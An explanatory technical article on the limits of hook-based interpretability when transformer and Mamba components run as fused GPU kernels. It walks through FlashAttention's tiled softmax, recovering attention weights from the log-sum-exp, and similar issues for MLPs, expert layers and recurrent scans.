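# What interpretability tools miss when they can only read the inputs and outputs of model components

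## Hooks, components and fused kernels

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Researchers run a model on some text, read the numbers that pass between its parts, replace some of them, and measure how the output changes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and relies heavily on hooks. A hook is a small function that a researcher attaches to a named part of the model. While the model runs, the hook receives that part's inputs or outputs and can replace them.

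Hooks give access only to a component's inputs and outputs. This is less limiting in the simplest transformer implementations, which write nearly every intermediate result to the GPU's main memory, where researchers can access it by editing the code. But models now usually run some of their steps as fused kernels, which are single GPU programs that carry out several mathematical steps, hold the intermediate results in temporary storage on the chip, and write out only the final result. The most common example is attention, the step in which a model moves information from one word to another. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes FlashAttention, the best-known fused attention kernel, as the default across modern language-model software. FlashAttention computes how much each word draws on each earlier word and then discards those numbers. Many claims about how models work concern those numbers, so it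 matters what researchers can still establish from inputs and outputs alone.

### One layer of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of it, a layer changes the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ twice:

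$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block adds information from the token and the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds a vector computed from that token's vector alone. Modern models also rescale the input to each block, which these equations leave out. Because each block only adds to the vector, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks. This is a large part of why researchers treat block outputs as the natural units of study.

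An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of all tokens up to that point, and the result decides how much of each value it collects:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

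Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vector, $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight (the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$), and $z_i$ is the head output. The softmax is the formula that turns scores into weights. A head's attention pattern is its full table of weights, with one row per query token.

Suppose a token can attend to three positions and its scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithm of the sum, about 2.41 here, is the log-sum-exp (LSE). Each head has one LSE per query token, and with it we can compute the weight for any score without the other scores. For the score of 1, the weight is $e^{1 - 2.41}$, or about 0.24.

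The block then concatenates the head outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the output projection, which returns the result to the width of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can get the same result by splitting this matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's output by its own slice, and adding up the products. This lets researchers describe what a single head adds to the stream.

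The MLP block is simpler. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a "neuron"), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to map them back to the stream.

### Hooks and activation patching

PyTorch, the library that many researchers use to run open models, builds a network out of modules. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a module packages learned parameters with a `forward` function that does the computation, and modules can contain other modules. For example, a model contains layers, a layer contains an attention block, and the block contains its projections. A user can register one hook to run just before a module's `forward` function and another to run just after it. Either hook can return a new value, which the rest of the computation uses. Hooks also work on modules that somebody else wrote.

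Activation patching reads an activation in one run and writes it into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The researcher runs the model on the Paris prompt and saves the output of one MLP block, then runs it on the Rome prompt with a hook that overwrites the same block's output with the saved one. If the prediction flips from Italy to France, that output has a causal role in the answer. The model computes everything after the patched point using the altered value, so the experiment measures the total effect of the change, including its effects through later blocks.

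Researchers usually measure a patch's effect using a difference of logits, the raw scores a model assigns to candidate next tokens. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) subtracts the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer from that of the clean prompt's answer, then measures how far the patch restores this difference. If the difference is +4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one, and +1 after patching, the patch has recovered half of the gap. Researchers can also patch a corrupted value into a clean run, or replace a value with zeros, noise, or an average over many prompts. Zeros and noise can push the model into states it would never reach by itself, which makes the result harder to interpret.

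The position of a hook determines which components an experiment can patch separately. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of the Qwen3 models, hooks the whole attention block and replaces its output after the output projection, just before it is added to the residual stream. This patch replaces all the heads in a layer together. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) instead hooks the input of the output projection, which is the concatenated head outputs, and replaces one head's slice at a time.

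*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches at the same point and adds two controls. In one, the replacement comes from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. In the other, the patch goes into randomly chosen heads outside the suspected circuit. The matched patch must outperform both controls to count as evidence for the circuit. These designs are careful, but each patch replaces the result of a head's attention rather than the attention weights that produced it.

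### Module, operation and kernel

A model's software has three kinds of boundary, and they often fall in different places, so the model does not have a single set of parts.

Whoever writes a model's code decides where the module boundaries go. PyTorch's documentation, for example, implements the same small network in two ways, with two linear layers and a nonlinear function (ReLU) between them. One version makes the ReLU its own module. The other calls it as a function inside a larger module's `forward`, which leaves nothing for a hook to attach to. A hook can still read the ReLU's output in the second version, because that output is the input to the next linear layer.

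Where an operation is placed in the code can also change what a familiar name, such as a layer's "output", refers to. In the Llama code of vLLM, an engine for serving models to users, each layer's last addition happens in the next layer's normalisation module. Each layer therefore outputs a pair of vectors whose sum is the residual stream. A hook that took only the first vector would record the MLP's output instead of the residual stream.

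An operation is a single mathematical step in the code, such as a matrix product or a softmax. Unfused attention, called eager attention, multiplies queries by keys, scales the result, applies the softmax and multiplies by the values. Each operation materialises its result, meaning that it writes the result to main memory, where other code can read it, so the attention weights exist there briefly. But if all these operations run within one module's `forward` function, no hook fires between them, and a researcher who wants the weights must change the code or make the function return them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for its Transformers library, defines an attention function as one that takes queries, keys and values and returns the output, and optionally the weights.

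A kernel is a program that the GPU runs. Ordinary PyTorch sends each operation to the GPU separately. After compilation, one kernel may carry out a whole group of operations, and the individual steps no longer happen as separate events (Chu and Li, 2026, *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*). These kernels have names like `triton_poi_fused_relu_addmm_0`, which do not map back to any single operation. Chu and Li had to build a tool to work out which operations a kernel's running time belonged to. It assigned 95 to 100 per cent of kernel time in two compiled workloads, but left more than 85 per cent unassigned for a recurrent network from one closed library. Knowing which operations a kernel contains does not recover the values that passed between them.

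For attention, the three boundaries line up so that hooks can't read the steps between the scores and the head outputs. In one of PyTorch's published attention modules, a single function call does the entire calculation from scores to head outputs, and its reshaped result goes directly into the output projection. vLLM wraps the equivalent step in a small module of its own, so a hook there can read the exact queries, keys and values going in and the head outputs coming out, but nothing in between. If the call runs a fused kernel, there is no Python code between the scores and the output where anyone could insert a hook or even a print statement.

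### Why engineers fuse kernels

Fusing kernels saves time by moving less data. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NVIDIA's A100 GPU has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Its on-chip memory is faster, at around 19 TB per second, but totals only about 20 MB, with 192 KB in each of 108 processors. A kernel loads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes its outputs back. A large matrix product spends most of its time on arithmetic, but a softmax spends most of its time moving data to and from main memory. A fused kernel loads the inputs once, does all the steps on the chip, and writes the outputs once.

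Dao and colleagues measured the effect of fusing the attention step in a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024-token sequences. Memory traffic for a forward and backward pass fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the fused version did about 13 per cent more arithmetic because it recalculated some numbers instead of storing them.

*AdaSplash-2* (2026) notes that compilers can fuse simple chains of operations automatically, but that attention typically needs a custom design. The softmax makes attention hard to fuse because its denominator depends on every score in the row. FlashAttention handles this by processing the row in blocks and keeping running totals.

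The size of the attention table explains why the effort pays. With $N$ tokens, a head has $N \times N$ weights. For 32 heads and 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), one layer's table takes

$$32 \times N^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes},$$

which is about 1 GB at 4,000 tokens and about 65.5 GB at 32,000. Eight times the text needs 64 times the memory. These figures are for a single sequence and count only the weights; an implementation that keeps the scores as well needs double. The head outputs, by contrast, grow in step with the text. If each is 128 numbers long, a layer's head outputs take 33 MB at 4,000 tokens and 262 MB at 32,000. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* quotes much smaller sizes for the table, 16 MB at 2,048 tokens and 1 GB per layer at 16,384, but those match a single head with four-byte numbers.

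Memory is still tight on newer hardware. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists up to 180 GB of main memory for the B200, so one layer's table at 32,000 tokens would fill more than a third of it. Each processor on the chip has 228 KB of shared memory, and the Blackwell generation adds 256 KB of "tensor memory" for intermediate results, according to *FlashAttention-4* by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues. That makes roughly 70 MB across the B200's 148 processors, far short of the 1 GB that even the 4,000-token table needs. The kernel therefore processes the table in tiles, typically 128 by 128 entries. *MpFA* (2026) describes another attention kernel for these GPUs that works the same way. It keeps scores and weights in tensor memory and writes only the final results to main memory, so the complete attention pattern never exists anywhere in the machine at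 one time.

### What a hook can reach

The table below covers a standard attention block with separate projections and a fused kernel in the middle. Before comparing queries and keys, Llama-style models rotate each one by an amount that depends on its token's position, so the vectors that enter the dot product differ from the projections' outputs.

| Value | Hook on the whole block | Hooks on the projections inside it | Only inside the kernel |
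|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | Yes | Yes, as the input of the query, key and value projections | No |
| Queries and keys before rotation | No | Yes, as projection outputs | No |
| Queries and keys after rotation | No | Not directly; the rotation is a fixed formula that a researcher can apply | No; they are usually the kernel's inputs |
| Values | No | Yes, as a projection output | No |
| Attention scores | No | No | Yes |
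| Attention weights | No | No | Yes |
| Log-sum-exp | No | No | Computed there; some kernels also write it out, but the block does not return it |
| One token's share of a head output (weight times value) | No | No | Yes, as a term in a running sum |
| Head outputs | No | Yes, laid end to end as the input of the output projection | No |
| One head's addition to the residual stream | No | Not directly; it is the head output times that head's slice of the projection | No; the code never computes it separately |
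| Block output | Yes | Yes, as the output of the output projection | No |

Everything that a hook cannot read is computed between the queries, keys and values and the head outputs. The word "invisible" needs some care here, because the quantities at both ends are known, and so is the formula that connects them. People use the word for three different conditions.

Hooks and other tools can't read a value if no copy of it is stored. Attention weights in a fused kernel are an example. In *Retrieving Attention Weights from scaled_dot_product_attention*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, anto1481 asked how to get them out of the fused call, and nobody who replied had found a way.

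A value that hooks can't read may still be recoverable if it is recomputed. One reply in that thread multiplies the queries by the keys again and applies the softmax. Another user ran out of memory on that multiplication, as expected from the arithmetic above, and a third suggested computing only the rows for the tokens of interest. For ten query tokens in a 32,000-token text, that cuts a layer's 65.5 GB to about 20 MB. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does something similar in a real-time robot controller. Its hooks save the inputs of the attention modules, the fused kernel runs unchanged, and a separate calculation rebuilds the attention map of one head in one layer.

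Recomputing an attention map lets a researcher read it, but editing the recomputed copy has no effect on the model. Editing can also fail when a hook reads the original values directly. When an eager attention block returns its attention weights alongside its output, a hook on the block can read them, but overwriting them there changes nothing downstream because the block has already used them. For an edit to take effect, the researcher has to change the weights before the block uses them to compute the head output, or calculate the head output that the changed weights would have produced and write that in instead.

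## What a fused attention kernel computes and discards

A recomputed attention map is only useful if it matches what the kernel did, so the steps below describe the kernel's computation in detail. They follow one query token in one head, although FlashAttention handles many query tokens in parallel.

### Softmax in tiles

FlashAttention splits the keys and values into tiles and goes through them once. It carries three quantities from one tile to the next: the largest score so far ($m$), the sum of exponentials so far ($\ell$), and a partial output ($u$), which is a vector as long as a value vector.

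The running maximum prevents overflow. The exponential of a score of 89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the softmax, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator, so implementations usually subtract the row's largest score. A kernel working in tiles can't determine that score until it reaches the last tile, so it subtracts the largest score so far and corrects its earlier totals whenever it finds a larger one.

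For a new tile $T$, the updates are

$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in T} s_j\right), \qquad \alpha = e^{m - m'}, \qquad p_j = e^{s_j - m'}$$

$$\ell' = \alpha \ell + \sum_{j \in T} p_j, \qquad u' = \alpha u + \sum_{j \in T} p_j v_j$$

The kernel starts with $m = -\infty$, $\ell = 0$ and $u = 0$. After the last tile, the head output is $z = u / \ell$ and the log-sum-exp is $m + \log \ell$.

These updates are exact. Before the new tile, $\ell$ is the sum of $e^{s_j - m}$ over all the keys so far. Multiplying it by $e^{m - m'}$ turns every term into $e^{s_j - m'}$, as if the kernel had used the new maximum from the start. The same multiplication corrects $u$, so the kernel never has to return to an earlier tile. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) derives the two-tile case in full, but its printed algorithm inverts the correction factor $\alpha$. Zadouri and colleagues print it correctly.

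For each tile, the kernel does the following:

1. It loads the tile's keys and values from main memory. The query is already on the chip and stays there.
2. It multiplies the query by the keys to get the tile's scores.
3. It updates the maximum and computes $\alpha$. It then has no further use for the old maximum.
4. It turns the scores into exponentials and discards the scores. In FlashAttention-4, the exponentials reuse the memory that held the scores.
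5. It adds the exponentials to $\ell$, multiplies them by the values, adds the result to $u$, and discards the exponentials.

After the last tile, the kernel divides $u$ by $\ell$ and writes out the head output and the LSE. For the last query in a 32,000-token text, with 128-dimensional value vectors, it computes 32,000 scores and 32,000 exponentials but writes out only 129 numbers, 128 for the head output and one for the LSE.

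### A worked example

Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first tile and 3 and 0 in the second, and the four values are 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Quantity | First tile | Second tile |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Running maximum | 2 | 3 |
| Correction factor | Nothing to correct yet | $e^{2-3} = 0.368$ |
| Exponentials | 1, 0.368 | 1, 0.050 |
| Running sum | 1.368 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 1.050 = 1.553 |
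| Partial output | 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 | 0.368 × 17.36 + 30 + 0.050 × 40 = 38.38 |

The head output is 38.38 / 1.553, or about 24.71, and the LSE is 3 + log 1.553, or about 3.440.

The kernel never computes this row's attention weights (0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032), even on the chip. It computes exponentials relative to the largest score seen so far, and divides only the final total. The first and third tokens both have an exponential of 1 in the table, although the third gets nearly three times as much attention. A tool that could read the chip's memory during the run would still have to put the exponentials from different tiles on a common scale.

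### Differences between versions

The original FlashAttention of Dao and colleagues held one tile of keys on the chip and looped over the queries. After each step it normalised the query's partial output and wrote it to main memory with the maximum and sum, then read all three back for the next tile of keys. In the example, it would have written 17.36 / 1.368, or 12.69, after the first tile, which is what the head would output if the last two tokens did not exist. The next step would have overwritten it. FlashAttention-2 swapped the loops, so that a query stays on the chip until its row is finished, and postponed the division to the end. It also writes out the single LSE in place of the separate maximum and sum. According to ICLR Blogposts, FlashAttention-3 overlaps the work on neighbouring tiles, calculating the exponentials for one tile while the chip multiplies queries and keys for the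 next.

FlashAttention-4 (Zadouri et al.) often skips the correction. It rescales the totals only when the maximum rises by more than a threshold, typically equivalent to a factor of 256. Otherwise, it keeps subtracting the old maximum. In the example, the rise from 2 to 3 is a factor of only 2.718, so the second tile's exponentials would be $e^{3-2} = 2.718$ and $e^{0-2} = 0.135$. The running sum would end at 4.221 and the partial output at 104.32. Dividing the output by the sum still gives 24.71, and the LSE is still 2 + log 4.221 = 3.440.

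The decision to rescale one query's row can depend on other queries. FlashAttention-4 decides for 32 threads at a time, with one row per thread, and rescales all 32 rows if any one needs it. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) removes the running maximum for causal attention. It uses the first tile of visible keys to set a fixed number to subtract from the scores, and recomputes tiles that fail a numerical check.

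Two kernels running the same model on the same text can therefore compute different running sums and unscaled exponentials, but their scores, LSE and head outputs are the same apart from rounding.

### Recovering a weight from the LSE

A researcher who has the LSE can turn any score into its weight:

$$a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}$$

In the example, the four weights are

$$e^{2 - 3.440} = 0.237, \quad e^{1 - 3.440} = 0.087, \quad e^{3 - 3.440} = 0.644, \quad e^{0 - 3.440} = 0.032$$

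The kernel does not write out the attention weights, but the queries, the keys and the kernel's settings determine them completely. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compute selected weights after the kernel has finished. Each weight takes one dot product between a query and a key, plus one exponential.

The stored LSE may need converting before it is used in the formula above. In Triton's *Fused Attention*, a readable version of FlashAttention-2 in the Triton kernel language, the forward kernel has two store instructions, one for the output and one for the LSE. The kernel uses powers of 2 rather than e, so for this row it would store 3.440 / log 2, or 4.963. Using 4.963 unconverted in the formula would give the third token a weight of 0.140 instead of 0.644.

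### What a recomputation has to reproduce

The identity's result is only as accurate as the scores that go into it. Hooks can read the queries and keys at the projections, but several settings applied between the projections and the softmax also affect the weights.

Position encoding comes first, and Volodichev and colleagues define their queries and keys as the vectors after this step. Llama-style models use rotary encoding, which rotates coordinates in pairs, and the fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token. If a query and a key point the same way in that pair and would score 3 from it without rotation, they score 3 × cos(1), or about 1.62, when they are one token apart. The score also depends on the exact rotation speeds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that some layers of these two models, whose weights are downloadable, use YaRN, which changes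 the speeds so that a model can handle longer texts.

Some models encode position after the query-key product instead. ALiBi subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens. In the version that PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* gives, the first of eight heads subtracts 0.5 per token of distance, so the score for a key four tokens back falls by 2 and its exponential shrinks to about 14 per cent of what it would have been. The kernel applies this penalty while the scores are on the chip, and neither the queries nor the keys contain it. Some models also change the scaling factor, which is usually $1/\sqrt{d}$.

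In many models, several query heads share one set of keys. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so eight query heads share each set of keys. In the usual layout, counting from zero, query head 20 uses key head 2. Pairing it with the wrong key head still produces a plausible attention pattern whose rows sum to one.

Masks determine which keys enter the sum. In a causal model, a token cannot attend to later ones. Dao's kernel skips tiles that lie entirely in the future, which make up about half of the score table for a long text. Padding masks hide filler tokens, and document masks separate texts that share one sequence. A sliding window hides everything beyond a fixed distance. If the window in the worked example covered only the last two tokens, the weights would be 0, 0, 0.953 and 0.047, and the output would be 30.47.

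Half of the layers in the gpt-oss models have an attention window of 128 tokens, and the other half have none. A recomputation that ignored the window would report attention to tokens that the windowed layers cannot reach. This matters most for the first token, where many models put a large share of their attention. Once that token has left the window, its weight is zero because of the architecture, regardless of the model's state at that layer. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), which studies how this pattern arises, therefore leaves gpt-oss out of its main comparison between layers.

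Score capping changes the relative sizes of the weights. In the usual formula, as given by PyTorch, the kernel replaces each score $s$ with $c \tanh(s/c)$, where $c$ is the cap. With a cap of 20, scores of 30 and 25 become 18.10 and 16.97. If those were the only two tokens, their weights would be 0.76 and 0.24, compared with 0.993 and 0.007 without the cap. In FlexAttention's FlashAttention-4 version, the cap is a constant in the compiled kernel, so a researcher has to get it from the model's code or configuration.

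Training can add dropout, which sets randomly chosen attention weights to zero and scales up the rest. Dao and colleagues save the random number generator's state instead of the pattern of zeros, so reproducing the weights the model used would require that state. Dropout is normally off when researchers study a finished model.

### Learned sinks

Some recent models add a learned term to the softmax denominator. The term is easy to overlook because it is a separate parameter that doesn't appear in the queries or keys.

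An ordinary softmax forces each head to distribute exactly 100 per cent of its attention, even when none of the tokens is relevant. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the remedy to a 2023 proposal by Miller, who added 1 to the denominator so that the weights could sum to less than one. The gpt-oss models replace the 1 with $e^{c}$, where $c$ is a number that each head learns:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{t} e^{s_{it}}}$$

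The sum runs over the tokens the mask allows. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design. The extra term has no value vector, so the share of attention it takes adds nothing to the head output.

Researchers call this term an attention sink, but they also use that name for heavy attention to the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) finds that gpt-oss-20b still attends heavily to its first token, particularly in the middle layers, despite having learned sinks. The paper suggests, without testing this directly, that the model uses the first token to add a roughly constant vector to the head output, which a learned sink can't do because it has no value vector.

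The table below takes the worked example, adds a sink with $c = 3$, and compares it with a second query whose scores are all 3 points lower.

| | Scores 2, 1, 3, 0 | Scores −1, −2, 0, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights if the sink is left out | 0.237, 0.087, 0.644, 0.032 | 0.237, 0.087, 0.644, 0.032 |
| Correct weights | 0.144, 0.053, 0.392, 0.020 | 0.017, 0.006, 0.046, 0.002 |
| Share taken by the sink | 0.392 | 0.928 |
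| Output if the sink is left out | 24.71 | 24.71 |
| Correct output | 15.03 | 1.77 |

Leaving out the sink inflates every weight in a row by the same factor, so the tokens in that row are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between rows or between heads can be badly wrong. The incorrect weights are identical for the two queries, but the second query's head is almost switched off, and its largest weight is 14 times smaller than the recomputed value. Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the output of an ordinary softmax, but it does change the output of a softmax with a sink, because the sink's own score stays fixed.

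A kernel can include the sink by adding $e^{c - m}$ to the running sum once. The LSE for the first query is then 3.937 instead of 3.440, and the identity gives the correct weights directly. If an implementation applies the sink after the kernel has finished, the stored LSE leaves it out, and the researcher has to multiply each weight by $1 / (1 + e^{c - \text{LSE}})$, which is 0.608 for the first query.

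To check any of these settings, a researcher can multiply the recomputed weights by the values, sum the products, and compare the result with the head output that a hook reads at the input of the output projection. The two should agree up to rounding. Checking that each row sums to one is much weaker, because rows computed with the wrong keys, the wrong window or a missing sink all pass, and the correct weights in a model with sinks fail.

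### Gradients with respect to the weights

Some interpretability methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change in an internal value would change a chosen result, such as the logit of the correct answer. PyTorch computes gradients in a backward pass that starts at the result and works back through the model. In eager attention, this pass includes the attention weights, so a researcher can request their gradient. A fused kernel makes that gradient unavailable too.

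The backward pass needs the attention weights to compute gradients for the queries and keys, but the forward pass never stored them. FlashAttention recomputes them, which is why it writes out softmax statistics such as the LSE. The backward kernel loads a tile of queries, keys and values, recalculates the scores, and applies the same identity, $e^{s - \text{LSE}}$, so this time the real weights do exist on the chip, one tile at a time.

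Let $g_i$ be the gradient with respect to the head output $z_i$. For each tile, the kernel computes

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j - g_i \cdot z_i)$$

where $R$ is the chosen result. It uses these to add to the gradients of the queries, keys and values, then discards them along with the weights. Triton's backward kernel writes only those three gradients to main memory. In FlashAttention-4, Zadouri and colleagues have the weights share chip memory with the scores, and the gradients of both share a second region with part of the query gradient, so each new result overwrites an earlier one.

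If $g$ is 1 in the original worked example, which has no sink, the gradients with respect to the four weights are the token values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The gradients with respect to the scores are −3.48, −0.41, 3.41 and 0.49. Raising the third score increases the output because that token's value, 30, is above the current output of 24.71, while raising the first score lowers the output towards 10.

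PyTorch treats the fused call as a single operation with queries, keys and values as inputs, so it has no tensor of attention weights to attach a gradient to. Recomputing the weights separately doesn't help, because the model's output does not depend on the copy. A researcher can still calculate the gradient for any single weight, because the first formula needs only the dot product of $g_i$ and $v_j$. A backward hook on the output projection can read $g_i$, and a forward hook can read $v_j$.

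## Other fused operations: MLPs, expert layers, compressed caches and recurrent scans

Fused kernels outside attention also discard intermediate values, but most of these are easy to recover. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 interpretability methods to run such methods inside vLLM, and found that eight hook locations covered all 20. Attention weights were the only values at those locations that vLLM did not already write to memory. But the paper's main test models were all transformers. Many newer models also have recurrent layers, which discard more intermediate values and are harder to patch.

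### Gated MLPs

Most current models use an MLP with three matrices instead of two:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each neuron's activation is a gate factor times an up value.

In a gated MLP, a hook on the input of the down projection reads only the product of the gate factor and the up value. A gate factor of 2 with an up value of 3 gives 6, and so does a gate factor of 0.5 with an up value of 12. If the up value rises by 1, the first product becomes 8 and the second 6.5. A researcher who has only the product can't tell which factor made a neuron active, or how the neuron would respond to a change in either one.

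vLLM merges the gate and up projections into one module, and a hook on that module's output reads both halves. Applying SiLU to the gate half gives the gate factors. If a kernel fuses the projection with the multiplication, this output disappears as well, but the MLP's input and weights still determine both factors. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* lists MLP inputs among the values that its capture tool reads from vLLM. Reading intermediate activations directly can be slower, because, as Blum and colleagues note, some of these reads force the engine to split a fused kernel.

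### Residual addition and normalisation

Engines often use one fused kernel to add a block's output to the residual stream and normalise the result. The kernel returns both the sum and its normalised version, since later layers need the sum. Suppose the stream holds (3, 0) and the block adds (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), and dividing it by its root mean square gives about (0.85, 1.13). A hook before the fused module reads the stream as (3, 0), before the block's output is added, and a hook after it reads (3, 4).

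The normalised vector alone does not determine the sum, because (3, 4) and (6, 8) normalise to the same result. A researcher who hooks only the next projection's input therefore cannot recover the sum's length. Some kernels also write their results over their inputs, so a hook has to copy the values it reads instead of keeping a reference to them.

### Expert layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of these experts' outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router.

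A hook on the router can read the scores, which show which experts ran and how much weight each received. Each expert's output is harder to read. Fast implementations store all the experts' parameters in a few large arrays inside one module, so individual experts have no modules of their own to hook, and the module returns only the weighted sum of their outputs. The separate outputs can't be recovered from that sum. With router weights of 0.5 each, for example, outputs of 4 and 0 give the same total as outputs of 2 and 2.

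The layer's input determines each expert's output, so a researcher can recompute that output by running the expert's parameters on the token's vector, an ordinary MLP calculation. Subtracting the result, scaled by the expert's router weight, from the layer's output removes that expert's contribution exactly. Forcing the expert's router score down is a different experiment, because the router then selects another expert in its place.

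### Compressed caches

During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks this cache by storing one compressed vector $c_j$ per token, which all the heads share, plus a small key that carries position. Each head has a matrix $W$ that expands $c_j$ into the rest of its key. The score needs only the dot product of the query and the key, which the kernel can compute in a different order:

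$$q \cdot (W c_j) = (W^\top q) \cdot c_j$$

Engineers call this weight absorption. It applies the matrix once to the query instead of once to every cached token. For example, let $W$ have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), with $c_j = (1, 3)$ and $q = (2, 1)$. Without absorption, the key is $Wc_j = (7, 3)$ and its dot product with $q$ is 17. With absorption, the query becomes $W^\top q = (2, 5)$ and its dot product with $c_j$ is also 17, but the key (7, 3) is never computed. Similarly, for values, the kernel sums the compressed vectors by attention weight and then expands the total.

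A researcher can compute any head's key exactly by multiplying the cached vector by that head's matrix. Editing one head's key for one token is harder, because changing $c_j$ alters the token's key and value in every head, and changing the absorbed query alters one head's scores for every token. Engines also commonly form the full keys while processing the prompt and use absorption only during generation, so a hook that works on the prompt may never fire on generated text.

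### The state inside a recurrent scan

Attention keeps a key and value for every earlier token. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. Mamba, a family of language models introduced in 2023, uses recurrent layers called selective state-space layers. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, give the update for one channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's internal vector:

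$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$, $h_t$ is a state of $N$ numbers, and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $\bar{B}_t$ sets how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer reads the state. All three depend on the current text, which is why the layer is called selective. $\bar{A}_t$ is diagonal, so the $N$ numbers in the state do not mix.

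A fused kernel called a scan runs this recurrence in on-chip memory. It saves the outputs and, if the model will continue the text, the final state. The state in the first Mamba models has 16 numbers per channel, so saving every state would take 16 times as much memory as saving the outputs.

Different states can give the same output. With $C_t = (1, 1)$, the states (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give 4. If the state stays the same and the next token has $C_{t+1} = (1, 0)$, the outputs are 3 and 2. Patching is also limited, because a hook that replaces the layer's output at one token changes what that token receives but leaves the state unchanged. The layer still computes its outputs at later tokens from the original state.

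The scan's inputs determine every state, so a researcher can recompute the states by running the recurrence in ordinary code. Mamba's original code has a fast path that runs the layer's projections, convolution and scan in one call, so hooks on the modules inside may not fire. In that case, the researcher has to start the recomputation from the layer's input.

### Attention weights for a layer without attention

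The recurrence also gives the influence of each earlier token. Starting from an empty state, the state after three tokens is

$$h_3 = \bar{A}_3 \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{A}_3 \bar{B}_2 x_2 + \bar{B}_3 x_3$$

Each later token multiplies an input's contribution by its own $\bar{A}$. Multiplying the state by $C_i$ gives the output as a weighted sum of inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_j$$

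Ali and colleagues call the table of these coefficients a hidden attention matrix. Suppose the state is a single number, $\bar{A}$ is always 0.5, $\bar{B}$ is 1, 2 and 1 for the three tokens, $C_3$ is 2, and the inputs are 10, 20 and 30. The states are 10, 45 and 52.5, so the third output is 105. The coefficients on the three inputs are 0.5, 2 and 2, which give the same result: 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 2 × 30 = 105.

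Unlike attention weights, these coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to one. Each channel has its own matrix, which is a sum of $N$ matrices, one for each number in the state. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision model with 384 channels per layer to a similar transformer with three heads. The input $x_j$ also combines token $j$ with the few tokens before it, because Mamba first applies a short convolution.

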